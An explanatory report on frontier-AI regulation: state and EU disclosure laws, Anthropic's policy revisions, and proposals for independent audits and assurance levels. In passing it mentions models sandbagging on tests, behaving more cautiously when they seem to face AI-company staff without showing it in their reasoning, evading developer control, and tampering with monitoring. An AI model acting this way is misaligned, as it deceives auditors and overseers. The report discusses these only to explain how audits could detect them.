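# Independent audits, mandatory incident reports and shared benchmarks as checks on AI companies

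## What disclosure shows and what it leaves to the company

Independent audits, mandatory incident reports and shared benchmarks let outsiders check what an AI company says about the safety of its products. Interest in them has grown because a simpler policy, disclosure, has limits. Under disclosure, a developer publishes or files its own statement about its systems, their risks and the precautions it takes. California, New York and the European Union have based their rules for the most capable AI systems largely on disclosure.

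The rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies usually publish a safety framework, which states the severe risks they track, the thresholds at which they act, and what they then do. A threshold is a level of capability, risk or harm that triggers a duty or a safeguard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for instance, has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For models above that threshold, the company promises to filter answers, control who may bypass the filters, and tighten security. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and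 Freund count eleven other companies that have since published one.

### What the three regimes require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including the developer's thresholds, the safeguards ("mitigations") it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must publish the framework, comply with it and review it every year.

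With each new frontier model, a large developer also publishes a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a non-public summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in 2025 and rewrote it before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Hochul's amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, copy most of California's text and take effect on 1 January 2027. But the bill text from the New York State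 Senate requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. Large developers must also send an office inside the Department of Financial Services a statement naming their owners and contacts, and that office may write further rules on reporting and publication.

Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The public sees little of what companies report, because the framework and a report on each model go to the Commission's AI Office, and companies publish summaries only where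 these help to assess or reduce the risk. But a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, by criteria it has largely written itself. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote an example framework drawn mainly from the Code, in which a company identifies risks, analyses them and then decides whether to accept them.

California and New York share one definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a significant part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also have done one of these things:

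- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The conditions exclude harm that builds up over thousands of small events, because the law requires a single incident. On a plain reading, they also exclude a cyberattack that a human hacker directs with a model's help, since the relevant clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The EU Code's list is somewhat wider and includes harmful manipulation of people.

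### Five ways to redefine mitigation

None of these duties specifies how much safety is enough. A company can truthfully publish everything SB 53 requires and still decide for itself what "mitigated" means. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic's documents, largely because the company publicly logs each revision of its policy. Anthropic had good reasons for some of these revisions.

A company can shorten the list of risks its own policy covers. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped radiological and nuclear risks, along with its references to cyber operations, which had only ever been under "active assessment". Williams and Freund note that the new text didn't explain the change, and they guess that the company had come to think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. SB 53 limits such narrowing by defining catastrophic risk in statute.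 To comply, Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control. But in a footnote to version 3.4 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" there in its plain meaning, not as defined in any statute. People who read only the voluntary policy, which is better known, see the shorter list.

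Developers set their own thresholds and can change them. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a threshold for models able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case", a documented argument that it had identified and mitigated the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, in its public log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, the company removed that threshold and kept a higher one.

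Since July, the threshold has been a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. In the policy's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing scale, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risk for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6, but it is no longer obliged to make the affirmative case.

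A threshold also means little without a test that can tell when a model has crossed it, and the developer picks the tests. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments a company carries out under its own framework. Their results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort made to bring out a model's full ability during a test. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. In October 2024, Anthropic reported in a review of its first year that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks specified in its policy with others it thought better. The company judged the risk of serious underestimation to be low, which may well be right, but outsiders had to rely on that judgment.

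Better effort does not always settle the matter either. In its February 2026 announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet passing was poor evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results too, and such trials take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. When the evidence is this loose, whoever interprets it has a lot of room. (Anthropic reports that it took the cautious reading in such cases and applied the safeguards.)

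A framework can also describe a safeguard without showing that it works. Anthropic's October 2024 plans laid out four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, classifiers that filter requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's restrictions. The design is sensible, and the plans explain what the layers are for, but they don't show how often a determined attacker gets through all of them.

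The same problem arises when a company changes what a safeguard has to withstand. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard, the stricter of the levels it had then defined, no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month. Both facts were public, and Anthropic's claim to meet the standard could be true even though the company had just made the standard easier to meet.

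Finally, a company can revise a framework that starts to restrict what it wants to do. SB 53 allows this as long as the developer publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The statute sets no test for whether the justification is good.

### The pause commitment in Anthropic's policy

The best-documented revision of this kind is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It shows how a company can weaken a voluntary promise, but it does not test SB 53 itself, because Anthropic handles its statutory duties in the separate compliance framework.

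The original policy rested on if-then commitments. If a model reached a given capability level, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place. The 2023 text committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". That first version allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second widened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones, on the ground that Anthropic's added risk would be small. The company would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

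Version 3.0 removed the implied promise to pause. It divided the old commitments into what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to resist a state trying to steal a model became one of the recommendations. In exchange, the company promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the company is proceeding. Existing safeguards stayed in place.

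Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that total risk depends on all developers, and that if a careful one stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that by stopping it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, that governments had moved slowly, and that one firm could not meet the highest security requirements alone. Williams and Freund also relate the argument that a company has reason not to declare a threshold crossed when doing so brings enormous burdens or even a halt.

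Critics mostly accepted that the old promise was unworkable, but objected to how Anthropic had used it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that people had relied on the commitment, and that breaking it made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later. He quoted Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Mowshowitz also saw a substantive change, because the old policy's exit applied when a rival crossed a threshold first, and Anthropic was now prepared to cross first itself. He credited the company with announcing the retreat openly before it had to act on it.

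Williams and Freund were hostile at first but came to be mildly in favour. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest statement of constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and that outside review of the Risk Reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

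Events since then have not settled the argument. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In November it delayed its next model by six weeks to work on protections, and chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). So a company can hold back without a rule that obliges it to. Mowshowitz had promised to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. Six weeks is probably too short to qualify, and the cost is hard to see, since the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). In any case, Anthropic still chose the length of the delay and the standard for ending it.

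### When the company's paperwork becomes the law

Research on older fields of law gives reasons to doubt that regulators will look past a company's own account of its safety, though in principle they could. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that organisations come to shape the content of the laws that are supposed to regulate them, a process she called legal endogeneity. She set out the theory at length in *Working Law* (2016), drawing on decades of research into employment discrimination in the United States.

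In Edelman's account, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures, which spread from firm to firm partly because advisers warned of lawsuits. Inside the firms, managers tended to recast complaints about rights as ordinary management problems, such as personality clashes. When cases reached court, employers pointed to their policies and procedures, and judges gradually came to treat their existence as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called these structures symbolic, meaning that they signal attention to the law. Some are also effective, and the problem arises when courts stop distinguishing those from the rest.

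*When Organizations Rule* (2011) provides quantitative evidence for the last step. Edelman and four colleagues coded a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that this kind of deference grew over time. Judges were most likely to defer where plaintiffs had little power, and where the legal theory made judges rule on an organisation's features without directly observing its behaviour. An official who reads a summary of a safety assessment, without access to the model or the tests, is in much the same position as those judges.

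Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, applied the theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He argued that privacy laws had grown stronger on paper, while companies responded with privacy policies, impact assessments, training sessions and records. Compliance staff tended to see the law as a way to keep the company out of trouble, and this paperwork came to replace actual protection of people's data. Waldman counted audits among the symbols, so adding them may not fix the problems with disclosure.

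In frontier AI the order of events is slightly different and, if anything, more favourable to the companies. Edelman's employers built their structures after the statute, whereas AI developers already had theirs when legislators wrote them into law. In SB 53's findings, legislators describe frameworks as an established "industry best practice", and the law requires a framework to explain how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did. A Brookings analysis likewise found that much of the law codifies practices that major companies claim to follow.

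Codifying an existing practice need not be bad, since it makes the practice harder to abandon and extends it to competitors who never adopted it. Edelman's theory also depends on deference by courts and regulators, which has hardly had time to develop under a law from 2025. A sign of such deference would be officials treating the existence of a framework as proof that the risk is under control.

### Is disclosure enough?

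The case for disclosure starts from how quickly the technology changes. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes a dilemma for governments. Regulating early may entrench rules that do not work, and waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design the precautions and disclose their reasoning, and later policy can build on what they disclose. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, similarly concludes that mandated transparency is the right starting point when detailed rules cannot keep up.

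Disclosure under these laws also has legal force. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not misstate its compliance with its own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A state can therefore enforce a promise that a company makes on its website. Disclosure gives critics real evidence, too. Nearly everything above about moved thresholds and narrowed standards comes from Anthropic's own publications, and a company that published less would have been harder to criticise.

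The main objection is that the laws set no minimum standard. In a critique of SB 53, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pointed out that nothing in the law stops a company from saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. The law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even if the company finds it in a model already in use. ARI also objected that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

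On verification, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues read the law more generously, as empowering public bodies to check what companies claim. ARI's reading seems closer to the text. SB 53 gives officials reports to read and makes companies keep unredacted copies of what they publish for five years, but it does not require anyone independent to examine the underlying evidence. Both sides trace their position to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned. The report proposed the "trust but verify" approach but also warned that transparency alone is insufficient, citing the tobacco companies' record of distorting what the public understood.

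A minimum standard is harder to write than this suggests. The version of New York's RAISE Act that ARI praised set one, requiring reasonable safeguards and barring the release of models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The 2026 rewrite removed those provisions after Hochul complained about specificity. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* records that the final law also omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts. Hochul had a point, since an engineer can learn very little from the word "reasonable". In Edelman's account, companies also end up defining such open words for themselves. A precise standard would avoid that but might be out of date within a year.

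*Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and emergency power to shut down AI systems. The proposal would take the state well beyond disclosure, but it does not specify who would do the checking or what they would check against.

There are three main tools for that work. In an audit, an outside party uses information the public cannot see to check a developer's claims and practices against a stated criterion. Illinois law already requires one. An incident report records an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have done so, whether or not the company foresaw it in its framework. A shared benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that applies to every company's models, so that no developer chooses its own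 test.

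## Choosing what an audit covers and how much the auditor sees

Before an audit of an AI developer starts, someone has to choose the criterion to audit against, the part of the company to examine and the information the auditor may see. These choices largely determine how much assurance a favourable report provides.

### How an audit differs from testing

AI companies already let some outsiders test their models, but most of this work is narrower than an audit. A capability test, also called an evaluation, measures how well a model does a set of tasks. In red-teaming, people attack a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses. Both produce facts, such as "the model broke into 12 of 40 test networks" or "two people got past the filter in nine hours". An auditor gathers facts like these, checks some of them, and judges whether the company meets a stated criterion.

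In a blog post, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. He finds it odd that papers on auditing so often combine the two, because the skills seem very different, and he suspects that third parties will need to generate only a small share of the facts that matter. The difference in skills is a good reason not to ask a team of hackers for the overall verdict. But an auditor who never reruns a test depends entirely on the company's figures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, describes assessors repeating a company's most important tests. This often reveals subtle problems, such as mistakes in how the company ran the original test, or scores that change when someone slightly rewords a question.

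Internal audits differ from external audits mainly in whom they serve. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that internal auditors report directly to the board and can, at least by design, see anything in the company. They may therefore know more than any outsider, but they work for the directors, even when the company hires an outside firm to do the job. An external audit is for people who cannot see the evidence themselves, such as regulators, customers and insurers.

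Researchers don't agree on what "audit" means. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a check on the results an AI system produces, and "assurance" for a wider check that also covers how people built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for auditing AI companies, uses "audit" for the wider check.

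### The criterion

An auditor can judge a company against its own safety framework, against a law, or against a standard that someone else has written.

The company's own safety framework is the easiest standard to audit against, because it already exists. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call this kind of audit a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. As of May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission compliance reviews.

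An audit can confirm that a company followed its safety policy even if the policy is weak. Suppose a developer promises to give each model a 50-question multiple-choice quiz on dangerous biology before release. If the model scores above 95%, the chief executive will "consider appropriate measures" within 30 days. An auditor checks the records for the year's four releases and finds that the company ran the quiz before each one and accurately reported scores of 84% to 92%. The auditor must therefore report full compliance. But the quiz tests knowledge, which is quite different from the ability to help someone build a weapon. The threshold is also so high that a very capable model could score below it, and a model that exceeded it would only oblige the chief executive to consider measures.

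Something similar could have happened with Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which the company narrowed in May 2025. An auditor working from the amended text would have had no reason to test the defences against sophisticated insiders.

A compliance review is useful even when the framework is weak. In the example, it would catch a company that skipped the quiz for one release, ran it on a different version of the model or reported a 96% as a 94%. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. A review also helps rivals by showing whether a company keeps its promises, since some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released.

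The exercise also exposes vague promises. One method that Homewood and colleagues describe is to turn the framework into a list of controls that an auditor can check. "We test before release" becomes "for every release there is a test record with an earlier date". Nobody can rewrite "consider appropriate measures" this way, and a competent auditor would point that out. Another method is to grade the maturity of each company process. Kim and colleagues tried a maturity rubric on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a tool that allocates housing assistance at a public agency. The early results were encouraging, but neither organisation resembles a frontier developer.

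A law can set a minimum standard that a company's own promises do not, but not every law does. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's section on frameworks, which requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each of ten subjects, much the same as those in California's SB 53, and to follow what it has written. An auditor could therefore fault a framework that leaves out cybersecurity, or a revision published without a justification, but the 95% threshold in the example would probably pass.

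The Illinois auditor's report must explain any material departure from the requirements and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given enough power to the senior people responsible. Even so, this is mostly an audit against the company's own framework, with a legal duty attached.

It is less clear whether the EU requires independent audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that some people read the AI Act and its Code of Practice as implying a need for independent auditors. Gomez and colleagues read the Code as requiring a company to make someone responsible for checking its risk management and reporting to the board, but letting the company choose an insider or an outsider.

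An outside standard would deal with weak frameworks directly, but no one has written a suitable one. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework is the voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023. Under California's SB 813, passed this year, a state agency is to convene working groups that will set standards for outside verifiers. The state is to certify these verifiers by 2028, according to Stan (2026) in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that contributed to the legislation and favours it, so its optimism about the timetable should be treated with some caution.

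Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply all available criteria together (the company's policies, the law and industry best practice) and to set their own measures where the company's are poor. But until a standard exists, a finding of inadequacy rests on the auditor's opinion, which the company can dispute and another auditor may not share. For now, it probably makes sense for auditors to report separately on whether the company did what it promised and whether they think the promise was good enough. A company with a weak framework could then advertise only the first finding, however.

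The criterion also settles which risks the auditor looks at. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories:

- deliberate misuse of a model;
- unintended behaviour, which includes loss of control;
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data;
- harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. The list covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier systems and those without very significant harm. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out the list's last category. Illinois uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, so an auditor there would have no clear mandate to examine a chatbot's effect on lonely users.

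### A model, a system or the whole company

An auditor can examine one model, a deployed system (the model together with its filters, tools, instructions and monitoring) or the whole company. Gomez and colleagues compared similar options for internal auditors. Audits of a model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities. They also cost the most, interfere most with releases and go out of date fastest, since people keep finding new jailbreaks. Audits of company governance, such as who can approve or stop a release, are cheaper and stay valid longer. Audits of deployed systems fall in between.

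Brundage and colleagues argue that the main unit of an audit should be the whole company, because risk comes from the way its parts interact. They use the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole from a finding about one part, even if that finding is accurate. They describe four ways this happens.

An audit can suffer from portfolio blindness, where the auditor looks at the most visible product and misses the others. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, including research models, previews for business partners and copies adapted for single customers. An auditor might correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled, even though staff are using a more capable, unreleased model that has fewer filters and permission to change the company's own code.

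Configuration drift happens when a system changes after an audit but the audit result isn't updated. This can happen even if the underlying model stays the same. If a company gives its chatbot access to a web browser in April, or loosens a filter for some users, a test from March no longer describes the product. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to expire once their assumptions no longer hold. They want auditors to review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, look again after each release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that change from day to day.

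A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe on its own. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack when a user asks for one outright, yet carry out every step when a program splits the plan into small, innocent-looking jobs. Testing the model alone can also overstate the danger, since strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

The last kind of error concerns security. A company may verify the users of its public service, limit their requests and watch for abuse, but poorly guard the servers that hold the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of these protections. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

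Auditing the whole company seems right in principle, but it is demanding, because the auditor has to understand models, computing hardware and corporate decision-making. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in an interview for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, since otherwise nobody can audit that role. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor bring in subcontractors. A company-wide audit with too few people could easily be shallower than a careful audit of a single system. In that case the narrower audit is more useful, as long as its report lists the systems it left out.

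### What each kind of access adds

An auditor who has only the public interface sees what a customer sees. Most outside evaluators had only this access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. They can find dangerous abilities that are easy to elicit. But when a model refuses a request, they often cannot tell whether it lacks the ability, was trained to decline, or was blocked by a filter. The company can help by providing a special interface that lets the auditor switch filters off, try several versions of the model and read the reasoning it produces before answering.

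With partial access to the model's internals, called gray-box access, the auditor can also remove every safeguard to estimate a rough upper limit on the harm the model could do if they all failed. With samples of the training and testing logs, the auditor can repeat the company's own tests and check whether it reported only the favorable results. Seeing some of the model's internal workings also helps the auditor look for sandbagging, which is when a model does worse on a test than it could. The auditor can also compare statistical signatures to check that the model being tested is the one the public is using.

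Full, or white-box, access includes the model's weights and training data. The auditor can then study the model's workings directly or retrain it, for instance to find out what someone who stole the weights could train it to do.

None of this would reveal a model the company had not mentioned. For that, auditors need records of how much computing power the company had and what it used it for. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they can perform roughly 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If the company can account for only 60% of that, about 1.2 × 10^26 operations are unaccounted for, which is enough to train a model above the 10^26 threshold in the American laws. The gap might be idle time or bad bookkeeping, but the auditor would know to ask about it. Doing this reliably is technically hard, and Brundage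 and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels of assurance to rely on what the company tells them about its computing use.

Auditors also need people who can explain the records. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily". Interviews can show whether staff follow the written procedure, who wrote the risk assessment and what pressure they were under. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and could publish what they found. Most evaluators now get far less access, but critics quoted in Krywko's article doubt that evaluators who share an office with the staff would stay impartial.

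An auditor testing from inside a company may also see different behaviour from what customers see. In August, researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to, and that their answers tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that an auditor should also test through an account that looks like an ordinary customer's. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an auditor is less likely to notice when it happens.

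### Protecting the company's secrets

Companies have sound reasons to restrict access. An auditor who sees how a company protects its model weights also learns where that protection is weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

In a merger, the buyer's advisers may study the seller's secrets in a "clean room", a sealed physical or digital space, and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work the same way, on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, with each auditor seeing only part of the evidence. The company could also log every file they open.

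A more technical option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip where the auditor can test a model without copying it or revealing the tests to the company. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Hiding the tests also helps because a company that knows the questions can train its next model to pass them.

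Some protections for company information make the auditor's job harder. An act passed by the Illinois General Assembly gives auditors a right to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes. But a company may require them to read the material on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act also does not mention staff interviews or direct access to the models. An auditor could argue that assessing internal controls requires interviewing staff, which seems correct, but might have to make that argument in the middle of an audit.

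If a company withholds information without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor assume the worst about it, as financial auditors may. This removes the incentive to hide bad news, but Buck Shlegeris points out that the score is then no longer the auditor's best estimate of the risk. The website AI Lab Watch at first rated Google poorly on security because the company disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind said they found the ratings less credible as a result. An audit report can avoid some of this by stating which conclusions are based on evidence and which on a refusal to share it.

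### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report usually can't see the evidence behind it, so they need a way to tell how thoroughly the auditor investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The level describes how much confidence the audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

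| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Special interface to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some company documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
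| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial internals of key systems; sample logs; computing records; internal safety documents; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods |
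| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models; any process, decision or relevant employee; extensive continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs; material misstatements | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware supply | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with significant investment |
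| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs throughout and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with significant investment |

The most important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, and might report that it reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Neither level can rule out fraud. Fortune likens AAL-1 to the external evaluations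 that companies already use, and by some professional standards it would not count as an audit. Brundage and colleagues include AAL-1 because it still provides better evidence than a self-assessment. They recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI generally, and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

AAL-4 is designed for a reader of the audit who expects cheating. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms treaty verification, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

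The cost figures are loose guesses, as the paper admits, and they could be low for work that makes heavy use of AI. According to Stan, METR's inquiry into the hacking of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text in which companies charge for their models. (OpenAI paid for the credits.) That was an incident investigation, not an AAL-1 audit, but the tokens alone would have consumed most of an AAL-1 budget. Even so, these sums are small for the companies concerned. Illinois's duty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of revenue. The time of senior engineers and lawyers may be a bigger burden.

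No law yet requires a particular assurance level. The Illinois audit resembles AAL-2 in covering the company's internal controls, but the Act sets no minimum duration and does not require the auditor to test anything. An outside review can involve very little. In the "minimalist" option that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. Illinois requires more, because the company must publish a redacted copy of the report, which must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed. Readers could use this to estimate the assurance level.

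### Whether anyone has reached AAL-2

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to be feasible by the middle of 2026. As of early December, no one appears to have announced completing one. A company could have commissioned one privately, but that would do little to reassure outsiders. The clearest public precedents are at AAL-1, where Brundage and colleagues place METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report.

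The forecast may have been too optimistic. It depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect secrets, and several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or assess AI systems. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that AVERI, the new nonprofit he founded to promote frontier audits, planned pilot projects but did not aim to become the auditor itself. Other organisations would have to carry out audits at scale.

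Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so one that began at the deadline could hardly finish before the spring of 2027. The companies could also meet the pledge with a few weeks of AAL-1 testing against their own frameworks.

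## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

The six companies that promised the White House they would hire an external auditor will each choose and pay their own. Companies have long hired their financial auditors this way, and the failures of that system are well documented. Those failures are probably the best guide available, because AI audits have almost no track record yet.

### How an auditor loses independence

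A company can influence its auditor at every stage of an audit. It usually chooses the auditor, so a firm known for harsh reports may get less work. It pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. It controls access to models, records and staff, and an auditor who upsets the engineers may start receiving documents late. It may also have a say in what the auditor publishes. Payment can also take the form of credits, which the company can stop supplying. OpenAI's credits made METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack possible.

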